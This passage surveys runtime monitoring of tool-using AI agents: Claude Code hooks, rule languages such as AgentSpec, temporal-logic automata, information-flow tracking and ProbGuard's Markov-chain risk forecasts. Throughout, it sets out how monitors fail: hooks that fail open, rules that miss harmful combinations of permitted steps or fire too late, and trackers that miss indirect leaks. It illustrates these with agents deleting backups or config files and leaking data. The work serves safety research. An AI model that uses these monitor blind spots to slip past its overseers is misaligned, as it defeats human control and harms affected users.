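# Runtime monitoring and forecasting of unsafe action sequences in tool-using AI agents

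## What does a runtime monitor see, and when can it act?

Runtime monitoring means checking a program's behaviour against stated requirements while the program runs. Here the program is an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, usually a call to an outside tool such as a command line, a browser or an email account, then reads the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. A monitor is software outside the agent that reads this run and scores or flags it. A monitor that can also block, change or stop the agent's actions is called a guard.

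Monitors look for violations, which are states or actions that break a stated safety requirement. A violation can occur in a single step, such as a command that wipes a disk, or build up over several steps that each look acceptable on their own. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clears out log files, where the harm appears only when somebody needs the logs for an audit. Whether a monitor can catch such a sequence depends first on what it can read and when the surrounding software lets it step in.

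### One turn of the loop

A run starts with the user's request. The model reads the request and descriptions of the tools it may use, then proposes an action. The program around the model (its harness) carries out the action, adds the action and its result to a record of the run, and calls the model again with that record. A monitor can step in before a proposed action runs, after its result returns, and before the next call to the model.

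Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, gives a working example of these points. A hook is a script, web endpoint or prompt that Claude Code runs automatically at a given moment. The PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call executes and can block it. If the agent proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, Claude Code sends the hook the name of the tool and the full command. A short script can check the command for `rm -rf` and return a denial with a reason. Claude Code then cancels the call and passes the reason to the model. If the script finds nothing, the call goes on to Claude Code's ordinary permission checks, because a hook that returns no decision does not approve the call.

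A guard can prevent the action itself only at this point, and even here it may fail open. According to Anthropic, a hook script that exits with the conventional Unix error code 1 and no valid output, or that overruns its time limit, does not stop the call unless the user has configured the hook to block the action on failure.

PostToolUse fires after a tool call succeeds. By then the email has been sent or the file has changed, so a monitor can warn the model about the step but cannot undo it. PostToolBatch fires later, after every call in a parallel batch has finished and before the next model call, so it is the first point at which a monitor can see all the batch's results.

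*PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places its guard just before the next model call and lists as a limitation that the guard cannot undo a tool call that has already produced a result. How serious this is depends on the tool. Stopping the agent at that point is too late if the call was a bank transfer, but it is in time if the call fetched a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it, because the harm would come from what the model does after reading the page.

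A Claude Code hook receives a session identifier, the working directory, the tool's name and arguments, and the path to a file that holds the conversation. Claude Code writes that file with some delay, so a monitor that relies on it alone may miss the latest messages of the current turn.

Other systems record more. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys what agent systems keep, from instructions and retrieved documents to memory writes and messages between agents. Even a detailed log can omit the link a monitor most needs, between an action and the source of the data it used. The log may show that the agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user. The model's written reasoning does not settle the question. Wang and colleagues treat it as more model output, since a model may cite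 a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

### Trajectories and prefixes

Jia and colleagues write the full record of a finished run, its trajectory, as

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ)

where x is the user's request, each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back. A monitor at work never has the whole of τ. It has a prefix, the part that exists so far:

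Pₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

with P₀ = (x), the bare request. If the task is to email a report to a colleague, x is the request, a₁ might open the report, o₁ is its text, and P₁ contains all three. Sending the email would be a₂.

A guard that acts before the next model call reads Pₜ and decides whether the model may choose another action. A guard that acts before execution also reads the proposed action, aₜ₊₁. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the second setup for its detection task, giving the guard the request, the history, the candidate action and, where available, the tool descriptions. Neither guard has the action's result, oₜ₊₁, so both can only infer what it will be.

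Jia and colleagues define an ideal function R* for the decision before a model call. It equals 1 when the next call should not go ahead and 0 when it may. R* can turn to 1 at Pₜ after being 0 for every earlier prefix, and the reason may not be visible in the newest observation. For example, "The stove is on" can be harmless in one run and alarming in another, depending on what came before.

### A pot on the stove

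*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent asked to prepare dinner while its user takes a phone call. The agent turns on the stove to boil water. While the water heats, it leaves the kitchen to handle another request, such as fetching a package from the front porch. The safety requirement is that the agent must not be away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each action is allowed on its own, but together they violate the requirement if the agent stays away too long.

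A reactive monitor evaluates the proposed action or the present state, without predicting later steps. A prefix classifier checks whether the run so far is already unsafe to continue. A forecasting monitor estimates whether a violation will occur at a later step. Suppose that at minute 4 the user also asks for help with the groceries in the car, and the agent goes to unload them. The table shows what each monitor might then output. The probabilities are invented, and the forecasting monitor's alarm threshold is 50%.

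| Minutes away | Situation | Reactive monitor | Prefix classifier | Forecasting monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent leaves for the porch, stove on | No violation | Safe to continue | 10% risk, no alarm |
| 5 | Package fetched, agent unloading groceries, stove on | No violation | Unsafe to continue, if it learned from examples that mark such runs as unsafe | 60% risk, alarm |
| 10 | Agent still outside, stove on | Violation | Unsafe to continue | Violation has occurred |

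At minute 5, the agent can still meet the requirement by dropping the groceries and going back, switching off the stove remotely, or asking a person for help. At minute 10, the same measures may prevent a fire, but the requirement is already broken. The prefix classifier may well raise an alarm at minute 5 too, but it classifies only the run so far and doesn't estimate how likely a violation is or when it would occur. Giving the reactive monitor a stricter limit of seven minutes would provide three minutes of warning, but it would also trigger an alarm on every harmless eight-minute errand.

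In the original example, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe the rule as forbidding an absence of more than ten minutes, but their formula also forbids an absence of exactly ten. The table follows the formula. Their monitor, which draws its probabilities from a statistical model of earlier runs, would not produce the rising figures shown here. For this rule it tracks three yes-or-no facts, which are the same at minute 1 and minute 9: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

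### What "proactive" means

Papers on agent safety often call a monitor proactive but mean different things by the word. Mou and colleagues call their guard proactive because it judges a tool call before the call runs. Jia and colleagues use the word for stopping a run before the next model call, in contrast to diagnosing the run from a finished log. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use it for a monitor that estimates the chance of a later violation and intervenes when that chance gets too high.

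A guard can thus block an action before it runs without predicting later steps. Chen and colleagues define reactive guardrails as those that assess the current state-action pair, a category that includes checks made before execution. From here on, "forecasting" refers only to estimates of what will happen at a later step. A check on a proposed action alone is reactive, and a monitor that judges whether the record so far permits another model call is a prefix classifier.

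Forecasts also differ in their horizon, the number of steps they look ahead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the horizon in actions. Horizon 1 is the action the agent is about to take, horizon 2 is the one after it, and each forecast covers only that action. A forecast at horizon 1 is therefore close to an ordinary check before execution. ProbGuard's basic forecast, by contrast, covers whether the run will stay safe from the current step onward, with no cut-off. The risk at exactly the third action from now could be 20% while the risk over the whole run is much higher, so figures from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

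Monitors can also differ in whether a higher threshold makes them stricter or more lenient. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues set a minimum probability of remaining safe, so raising the threshold makes their monitor stricter. In their example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the monitor raises an alarm because the estimated probability is 0.86 and the minimum is 0.9. A monitor that scores risk would compare 0.14 with a maximum of 0.1 in the same case, and raising that maximum would make it more lenient.

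### How to score a monitor

The first three rows of the table use an example of 100 runs, 10 bad and 90 good. A monitor raises an alarm on 20 of them, 8 bad and 12 good. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUPRC stands for the area under the curve of precision against recall.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
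|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 8 of 20 alarms, or 40% |
| Recall | Share of bad runs that set off an alarm | 8 of 10 bad runs, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of good runs that set off an alarm | 12 of 90 good runs, or 13% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random bad run scores above a random good one | 1 bad run and 99 good, of which 5 score higher: 94 of 99 pairs in the right order, or 0.95 |
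| AUPRC | Precision averaged over the levels of recall | Same 100 runs: the bad run comes sixth, so precision on reaching it is 1 in 6, or 0.17 |
| Calibration | Match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Of 200 forecasts of "30%", about 60 come true |
| Warning lead | Time or steps from the first alarm to the event | Alarm at minute 5, violation at minute 10: 5 minutes |
| Task completion | Share of runs in which the agent does what the user asked | 60 of 100 runs without a guard, 48 with it: 12 points lost |

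The table omits plain accuracy because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right about 90 of the 100 runs, while the monitor in the example is right about 86. Zhao and colleagues therefore report recall on risky cases alongside accuracy. They also check whether a warning names the right rule, since an alarm can be correct by luck. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 53% in this example.

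AUROC and AUPRC both measure how well scores rank bad runs above good ones, without fixing a threshold. They can differ widely when bad runs are rare. In the example, the bad run outranks nearly all the good ones, so the AUROC is excellent. But a reviewer working down the list would check five good runs before reaching the bad one, and this lowers the AUPRC. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever the share of bad runs, while their AUPRC in a large sample is roughly equal to that share, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing it.

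It also matters whether a rate is measured per step or per run. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe steps has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a safe run of 20 steps, if the errors are independent. Jia and colleagues report false blocks both per prefix and per run. They also use a stricter test of timing, exact-boundary detection, which requires the guard to flag the first unsafe prefix after letting every earlier one pass.

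A monitor can rank runs correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Halving all of a calibrated monitor's scores would leave the ranking unchanged, but a score of 30% would then mean a 60% chance of a violation. This doesn't matter if the threshold is chosen by trial and error, but it does if the threshold is meant as a literal limit on risk, such as 10%. Calibration is also hard to measure once a guard is in use. If an alarm leads the agent to turn off the stove, nobody learns whether a violation would have occurred. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in their prediction tests by using recorded runs, which show whether a violation followed.

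Warning lead, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call advance warning time, should never be reported alone. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run has the longest possible lead and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A lead can also be too short to use. For example, a two-minute warning is little help to an agent that needs three minutes to walk back to the kitchen.

### Breaking a rule and failing a task

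So far, a "bad" run could have meant one in which the agent fails its task or one in which it violates a safety requirement. All the prediction measures in the table work equally well for both, but the two sets of runs can be quite different.

Chen and colleagues describe an agent that completes its task unsafely. It has to set up a Python environment for a project, and to get the code running it changes the version of Python that the whole system depends on. The code works, but package managers and other services break. In the kitchen example, a run would fail without breaking any safety requirement if the agent could not find a pot, never lit the stove, and reported that there would be no dinner. A monitor that forecasts task failure should flag the kitchen run and pass the Python run, while one that forecasts safety violations should do the reverse.

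Evaluations can score safety and task completion separately. Zhao and colleagues report both task success and safe success, and a task completed with a violation along the way counts only towards task success. Mou and colleagues measure how well their guard detects unsafe tool calls and, in separate experiments, how many legitimate tasks the guarded agent still completes. They also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacker-planted malicious tasks that the agent carries out.

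The categories still conflict in some cases. AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under attack, includes denial-of-service attacks, which aim to keep the agent from finishing its work, and counts them as successful whenever the user's task fails. A guard that stops the run when it detects such an attack therefore causes the attack to be counted as successful. Jia and colleagues leave these attacks out of their count because their guard responds to danger by ending the run.

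## What do fixed rules catch, and what do they miss?

A fixed rule is a condition that somebody writes before the agent starts and that software checks during the run, such as a ban on `rm -rf`. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the defences that come with tool-using agents as mostly rules, most of which examine a single call or prompt. Such rules take little computation and stop most of the violations their writers had in mind. They do much worse when the safety of an action depends on what the agent did earlier, although letting a rule check a record of earlier actions removes some of that weakness.

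### How an AgentSpec rule works

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing rules. A rule has a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement action. The trigger is the event that starts the check: an action that is about to run, a change in the agent's surroundings, or the end of the task. The predicates are yes-or-no tests, and the rule applies only if all of them come out true. The enforcement action is what happens next. Their first example guards bank transfers:

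```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. The agent proposes a transfer, and AgentSpec holds the call while it evaluates the predicate. If Bob is the user's son, the condition "not a family member" is false and the transfer goes through. If the agent has picked a new colleague who is also called Bob, the condition is true and AgentSpec prompts the user to confirm. The transfer then goes through only if the user approves it, and otherwise the task ends.

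A rule can also stop the run or carry out a predefined action, such as increasing a car's following distance. Alternatively, it can send the agent's own language model a note that the planned action breaks a rule, and the model then plans a correction.

Predicates are ordinary program functions, so the transfer rule is only as accurate as the list of family members it uses. The formal definition lets a predicate use the user's request and the whole trajectory. According to the paper, though, a check before an action needs only the current state and the action. The paper's written-out examples use only those two inputs, so they are reactive rules that store no history themselves.

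### What the rules prevented

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, a household robot and the driving software Apollo. They wrote the rules for the coding agent and the robot by hand and took the driving rules from earlier work. In a second experiment, they used OpenAI's o1 to generate the rules.

| Domain | Test | Handwritten rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 instructions to write or run risky code | Over 90% of risky programs intercepted | 87.26% of risky cases caught |
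| Household robot | 250 dangerous instructions in ten hazard categories | None carried out; without rules, up to 78.57% in a category | Precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% |
| Driving | 8 scenarios | 8 of 8 passed | 5 of 8 passed |

The code and household results measure violations. The driving set mixes violations with task failure, since in one of its scenarios a car gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle and never finishes its journey.

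In the code tests, according to the paper, the agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two of the 25 risk categories, however, the agent had written harmless code instead of what the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

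In the coding test, the handwritten rules also had an advantage they would lack in daily use, because the researchers developed them from descriptions of the same risks used in the test. The results show that AgentSpec can express the necessary rules, but they provide little evidence of how well it would catch dangers that nobody described beforehand.

Evaluating the predicates adds very little time to a run. It took 2.83 milliseconds on average for code, where runs took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, where runs took 9.82 seconds. Waiting for a user to confirm, or for a language model to reconsider, takes additional time.

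For code and the household robot, o1 wrote rules from a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and a tenth of the risky cases, and the researchers tested those rules on the rest. The paper's household figures conflict. It gives 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped, but it puts recall, which normally means that same share, at 70.96%. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed about three risky cases in ten. One rule did not treat putting a kettle full of wine on a stove as unsafe. For driving, o1 wrote a speed limit for fog and rain that applied only in the fast lane.

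### From written policy to checks

Many organisations already have rules written as prose in a handbook or privacy policy. Two systems use a language model to convert these rules into a form that a program can check.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) checks an agent's actions against written rules, such as one barring administrative staff from reading lab results. When the agent acts, the guard's language model plans the check, then writes and runs a short program to perform it. On 316 queries to hospital records, GuardAgent was more than 98% accurate with each of four language models. On 200 web tasks with rules such as "no car hire without a driving licence", its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 93%.

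Xiang and colleagues also asked the same models to judge in words instead of writing a program. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the hospital queries, compared with 98.7% using generated code, and 82.5% on the web tasks, compared with 90%. In one case, a nurse's query needed the diagnosis database, which nurses may not open. The model that judged in words added that database to the nurse's permitted list and granted access, while the generated program checked the query against the real list and refused.

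*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts with whole documents, such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook. GPT-4o extracts individual rules from them and writes each one in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic so that it can describe the order of events. ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so when an agent proposes deleting data, it retrieves only the rules relevant to deletion. It then searches the run's history and the current observation for the facts needed to check those rules, and verifies each rule with a program. Some extracted rules will be wrong or unimportant, so each has a learned weight in the final verdict.

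ShieldAgent was right about 91% of the time on its developers' own benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. It took more than 30 seconds and about ten GPT-4o queries per sample. Chen, Kang and Li also ran it alongside a working web agent and measured the share of completed tasks that complied with policy. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that share rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so nearly half of the completed tasks still broke a rule.

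Both systems run the final check mechanically, so errors are more likely to come from the model's earlier work, such as mistranslating a rule or getting a fact wrong.

### Five ways for a rule to fail

**The harm lies in a combination of permitted steps.** Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, a set of test runs from office work, describe an agent that prepares a review of a loyalty programme for a marketing partner. As tool calls, with invented names for all but the last, the run is:

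`open_dashboard("loyalty")` → `export_fields("top repeat buyers")` → `fill_form("partner review")` → `submit_form()`

Each step is a normal part of the job, but the finished form combines customers' identifying details with their purchase histories and goes to an outside company. A rule that checks only the submission would miss the problem because submitting a form is ordinary. A rule against exporting customer fields would catch it, but would also block internal reports.

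**The rule fires when prevention is no longer possible.** An agent has to free up disk space and then update a database:

`delete_old_backups()` → `migrate_database()` → migration fails halfway → rule fires: restore the latest backup

The rule is sensible and fires exactly when its condition is met, but by then there is no backup left to restore. Rules for physical systems can also fire too late. AgentSpec's rule against collisions triggers when the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away. It passed the paper's own scenarios, but a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, so this trigger alone comes too late if the vehicle ahead is stationary. *ProbGuard*, co-written by all three researchers who created AgentSpec, criticises AgentSpec for detecting violations only when they are imminent or have already happened.

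**Nobody wrote the rule.** Suppose a user asks an agent to remove unused configuration files from a Linux server, and a rule protects the password files `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/shadow`:

`list_files("/etc")` → `read_file("/etc/fstab")` → `delete_file("/etc/fstab")`

The deleted file specifies which disks the computer attaches when it starts, so the next restart may fail. No rule fires, because the list of protected files doesn't include it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun found this weakness in o1's rules, which sometimes protected the configuration files mentioned in the examples but missed similar ones.

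**The meaning of an argument depends on earlier context.** Another case from Cong and colleagues concerns an agent that sends a customer a copy of an order notice. Again only the last call has its original name:

`open_order(118)` → `find_contact("current case")` → `attach_notice()` → `send_notification()`

The agent's last call is safe if the contact it found is the verified customer on the order. If the contact is somebody else connected with the case, the same call discloses the customer's order to the wrong person. To tell the two runs apart, a monitor needs information about where the contact came from and whom the order belongs to.

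**A rule strict enough to be safe blocks ordinary work.** A household robot is asked to water a plant:

`find("mug")` → `fill("mug", "water")` → `pick("mug")` → `find("houseplant")` → `pour()`

One of o1's rules would stop this run, because o1 turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring. The handwritten version checks a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else. This is much better, but it still blocks pouring into a dog's bowl until somebody adds the bowl to the list. With the full set of handwritten rules, the robot completed 54.26% of safe household tasks, down from 58.62%.

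### The same action after two different histories

LatentRiskBench measures how much an action's safety depends on context. Its core is 100 risky runs, each paired with a harmless run that ends in the same action. In one pair, the agent publishes a promotional product update, with the required approval in the harmless run and without it in the risky one. Cong and colleagues kept a case only if no single step revealed the violation and if rewording the earlier steps, without changing the underlying facts, left the verdict unchanged.

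Two evaluators, both based on the small language model GPT-4o-mini, then judged the risky runs. The first received the policies and the final action, including its arguments and visible content. The second also received the user's request, the earlier steps, and background records such as approvals and sensitivity labels. It was instructed to work out the relevant state of the workflow before judging the action.

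The action-only evaluator caught 9 of the 100 violations, and the evaluator that reconstructed the state caught 96. The second evaluator also passed 94% of the harmless twins, so its high detection rate did not come from flagging every run. Both evaluators caught every violation in 24 control runs where the action itself revealed it. Four other language models gave similar results, with detection rates of 7% to 13% from the action alone and 88% to 97% from the reconstructed state.

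The 87-point gap shows how much a check on the action alone misses when the decisive fact is outside the action. It doesn't measure how often that happens, because Cong and colleagues built the cases so that the final action would look harmless. The second evaluator also had the background records, so the gap doesn't come from history alone. A simple rule that looked up the approval before publishing would catch the missing-approval case without any memory of the run.

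The researchers also tested existing kinds of guard on the benchmark. The table shows the share of violations that each one left in place.

| Guard | Violation visible in the action (24 runs) | Violation depends on state (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 92% | 100% |
| Rules on single steps | 76% | 100% |
| Rules that read the earlier steps | 50% | 92% |
| Language model as judge | 25% | 67% |
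| GuardAgent | 17% | 39% |

The single-step rules missed 76% of the violations that were visible in the action itself, although the action-only evaluator caught all of them. The rules missed these violations because they didn't cover those actions, not because they lacked memory. The rules that read the earlier steps still missed 92% of the state-dependent cases, because they didn't extract the facts that the policy depended on. With every guard, agents still completed at least 94% of the harmless workflows.

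It is much less certain how common such cases are in practice. Cong and colleagues sorted the risky items in seven safety benchmarks and found no state-dependent ones in four. The highest share was 42 of 301, in R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise risk in records of agent runs. A guard can therefore do well on most established tests without handling state-dependent risks.

They also audited four weeks of logs from a marketing agent at an e-commerce company. Only 8% of the risky workflows ended in a visible violation, but the residual risk, which counts proposed actions that would break policy given the state of the workflow, was 61%. Both measures cover only risky runs, so the 61% doesn't describe everything the agent did. The audit used recorded runs and didn't block any actions. It took a median of 430 milliseconds and cost about $0.0028 per action, which is slow compared with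 AgentSpec but practical for actions that have effects outside the company.

### Rules that remember

Rules can also take earlier calls into account, which the comparison so far has ignored. Programmers have long written monitors that track earlier events. The simplest kind is a finite automaton, which is a short list of states with instructions for moving between them.

The automaton for the rule "no external message after reading a private file" needs three states. *Clean* means the agent has read no private file, *Private* means it has read one, and *Violation* means it has then sent an external message.

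| Current state | Agent reads a private file | Agent sends an external message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Private | Clean | Clean |
| Private | Private | Violation | Private |

In linear temporal logic the rule is G(read_private → G ¬send_external), where G means "at every point from here on". To enforce it, a guard looks up the next state before each call and blocks any call that leads to *Violation*. Here is the automaton on two runs that contain the same email to a client:

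| Step | Safe run | State | Unsafe run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `send_email("client@example.com")` | Clean | `read_file("private/salaries.xlsx")` | Private |
| 2 | `read_file("private/salaries.xlsx")` | Private | `read_file("public/agenda.txt")` | Private |
| 3 | `send_email("boss@ourfirm.com")` | Private | `send_email("client@example.com")` | Blocked |

The boss's address is internal, so the safe run continues. The client email is the same call in both runs, so a rule that checks only the call can't allow it in the first run and block it in the second. The automaton can, because it also tracks whether the agent has read a private file, which is the only fact it needs to store. In Claude Code, a PostToolUse hook could record that fact after the read, and a PreToolUse hook could check it before the email.

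More expressive languages also let a rule store values. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and a call may go ahead only if the history plus that call is the beginning of a permitted sequence. A policy can also store a value from one step and compare it with a later value. For the order notice, it could store the verified contact from the order record and require the notification to go to the same person. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses a temporal logic that also covers data values, with an existing monitoring program, MonPoly. The paper notes that a programmer can get a similar check over a limited history with enough custom code, so a formal language's main advantages are reuse and a precise meaning.

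However, rules in Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), can refer to the results of earlier tool calls but not to the result of the call under review or any later call.

### Following the data

The three-state rule also blocks harmless messages. Once the agent has opened the salary file, it can't even tell a client that the meeting starts at three. Information-flow tracking is meant to be more precise. It gives each document or tool result a label, such as "public" or "private", and anything computed from them inherits the strictest label among its inputs. The guard then compares the label on an outgoing message with what the recipient is allowed to receive. The labels link an action to the source of its data, which ordinary logs often fail to do.

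Inheritance is harder to follow in a language model than in a spreadsheet because any part of the input may affect any part of the answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents Fides, a system that cautiously gives each model response the labels of every message and tool description in its input. The paper calls this sound but possibly "overly conservative". Once the context contains one private file, all the model's later messages count as private, which makes the tracker about as strict as the automaton.

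Software can loosen this by identifying which messages influenced a response and generating it again from those messages alone, so that a reply about the meeting time stays public. It can also replace sensitive data with variables that it tracks outside the model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that variables reduce unnecessary labelling, but that tracking them, or running the model several times, adds substantial delay.

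Tracking can also miss influence that leaves no copied text. If an agent reads a salary file and then answers "yes" when asked whether anyone earns over $200,000, the answer copies nothing from the file but still reveals something about it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares Fides with a newer tracker, NeuroTaint. Based on its counts, Fides appears to have missed 23 of 40 cases of indirect influence and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no data had flowed. NeuroTaint missed 3 and raised 1 false alarm. NeuroTaint's developers produced these numbers, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues advise extra caution about research on runtime enforcement and information flow because much of it has not been peer reviewed.

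### The case for deterministic enforcement

Despite these difficulties, rules have advantages over a language model acting as judge. A deterministic rule always returns the same result for the same history. A company can test it before use, replay an old log through it after an incident, and point to the line that blocked or allowed an action. An auditor can read the transfer rule and challenge it without knowing any machine learning.

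The automaton also provides a kind of assurance that test results don't, because the guard blocks its only route from a private read to an external message. This holds however long the run is, whichever model drives the agent, and whatever an attacker has hidden in a web page. If a judge is right 98% of the time on a benchmark, that is evidence only about similar cases, and an attacker will look for different ones.

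That assurance holds only if the guard labels events correctly, which requires identifying private files, external addresses and calls that send messages. This is manageable when the agent has a dozen narrow tools, but much harder when one of them is a command line, because `python upload.py` may send a file anywhere and looks like any other script. AgentSpec's rule for untrusted websites, for example, checks whether a program contacts a site outside an approved list and also prints or writes content, but not whether the content came from that site. AgentSpec acknowledges that tracking the data would be more accurate.

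Rules lose part of this advantage when they call a language model. AgentSpec can prompt the agent's model to reconsider, and *Sapien* can send conditions written in plain language to a model that classifies them. Such conditions can cover questions that are hard to put into code, but the model's answers may vary, and hostile text might influence them.

### Which limits remain

Harmful combinations and context-dependent arguments are mainly problems for rules without memory. An automaton can catch the private file followed by the external email, and a rule with stored values can check that the order notice is going to the right recipient. But someone must decide in advance which facts the rule should store. LatentRiskBench's history-reading rules scored poorly, which shows that access to earlier steps helps little without that decision.

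Any set of rules can leave out an unsafe action. An organisation can guard against this by refusing everything that no policy permits, as *Sapien* does. The agent then could not delete `/etc/fstab` without permission, but it would also have to stop whenever a legitimate task required a step that nobody had foreseen. A prefix classifier trained on examples might recognise some unsafe runs that no rule describes, though it will also make mistakes.

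A rule that tracks earlier actions can protect private data with less disruption to ordinary work, because it can block external email only after the agent has read such data. Tracking actions doesn't determine what counts as "private", or which objects may get wet. When a requirement depends on judgement, any fixed wording will be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

Better fixed rules can solve only some cases of late alarms. A rule that remembers earlier events could have blocked the database migration once the backups were gone, because the danger followed from a known fact. In the kitchen example, the danger depends on how long the next errand will take, which can't be determined from the record. A stricter time limit would give earlier warning but also cause false alarms.

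## How can a monitor compute the probability of a later violation?

A monitor can't tell from the current run how long the agent's next errand will take, but it can estimate the risk of a violation from records of earlier runs. If the agent has left a lit stove 100 times and stayed away too long 38 of those times, the monitor can put the risk at about 38% as soon as the agent walks out of the kitchen. ProbGuard uses this method. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues released the first version in August 2025 under the name *Pro²Guard* and wrote the current one for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference.

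ProbGuard models the agent as a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. Each probability depends only on the current state. This assumption keeps the calculation simple, but it often doesn't hold for a language model, whose next action can depend on anything in its record of the run.

### Turning runs into counts

A household simulator can record the position and condition of every object in a room. Hardly any two moments in its logs are then identical, so a monitor can't estimate probabilities by counting how often the same state recurs. ProbGuard first reduces each moment to the values of a few yes-or-no predicates. A rule against running a microwave with a fork inside needs only two predicates, which are whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Each moment becomes a short string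 of bits (a bit vector), with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and 11 is the unsafe state. In general, k predicates give at most 2ᵏ states.

The technique is older than language-model agents. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Jingyi Wang, Jun Sun and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it by replacing each log entry with 1 if a particular variable is greater than 1, and with 0 otherwise. One four-step log becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and another becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. Discarding everything else in the logs is the purpose of the method and also its main risk.

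ProbGuard then counts how often the recorded runs moved from each state i to each state j. In the fork example from 2025, the records contain 184 steps from the starting state, and 31 of them led to one particular state, so ProbGuard estimates the probability of that move as 31/184, or 17%.

Raw counts give a probability of zero to anything that didn't happen in the recorded runs, and violations are often rare. ProbGuard therefore adds a small constant α to each count, a method called Laplace smoothing, but only for moves that are physically or logically possible:

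C̃ᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ + α if the move from i to j is valid, and 0 otherwise

P̂ᵢⱼ = C̃ᵢⱼ / Σₖ C̃ᵢₖ

Here Cᵢⱼ is the raw count of moves from i to j, and P̂ᵢⱼ is the estimated probability of that move. Suppose the records contain eight steps that begin with the agent away from the lit stove. The agent came back in five, stayed away in three, and never broke the time limit. With α = 1, these counts become 6, 4 and 1, so the estimated probability of a violation at the next step is 1/11, or about 9%. The probability of moving directly from "away" to "dinner finished" stays at zero because the agent has to come back first.

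The developer has to specify which moves are valid, for instance that a broken plate can't become whole again. Without this restriction, smoothing would also assign probability to impossible moves. The choice of α matters most in states with few recorded steps. In the example, α = 0.1 would reduce the 9% to 1.2%, and neither figure comes from an observed violation.

### Solving for the risk

The table gives only single-step probabilities. To compute the probability of a violation over the rest of the run, the monitor has to account for every path the agent might take, including those where it leaves the kitchen, comes back, and leaves again.

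This example uses a chain with invented probabilities and two states in which the run is still open. The stove is on in both states. The agent is in the kitchen in state K and away in state A.

| From | Dinner finished, stove off | To K | To A | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Let v(K) and v(A) be the probabilities that a run now in K or A will eventually end in a violation. Each equals the average of the risks one step later, weighted by the probability of each move:

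v(K) = 0.3 v(A) + 0.1 v(K)

v(A) = 0.5 v(K) + 0.3 v(A) + 0.2

The first equation gives 0.9 v(K) = 0.3 v(A), so v(K) is a third of v(A). Substituting this into the second gives 0.7 v(A) = v(A)/6 + 0.2, so v(A) = 0.375 and v(K) = 0.125. Of the 0.375 risk from A, 0.2 is the chance of a violation at the next step. The other 0.175 comes from runs that stay away longer, or return to the kitchen and leave again, before a violation.

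ProbGuard's threshold θ is the minimum acceptable probability of never reaching an unsafe state. That probability is 0.875 from K and 0.625 from A. At θ = 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm in A but not in K. At θ = 0.9, it raises an alarm in both, so it would interrupt the agent as soon as the stove is on, even if the agent is standing next to the stove.

If every run starts in K and the probabilities are exactly right, 24 typical runs divide as follows. In 16 the agent never leaves the kitchen, in 5 it leaves but finishes safely, and in 3 it commits a violation. This determines how well each threshold performs:

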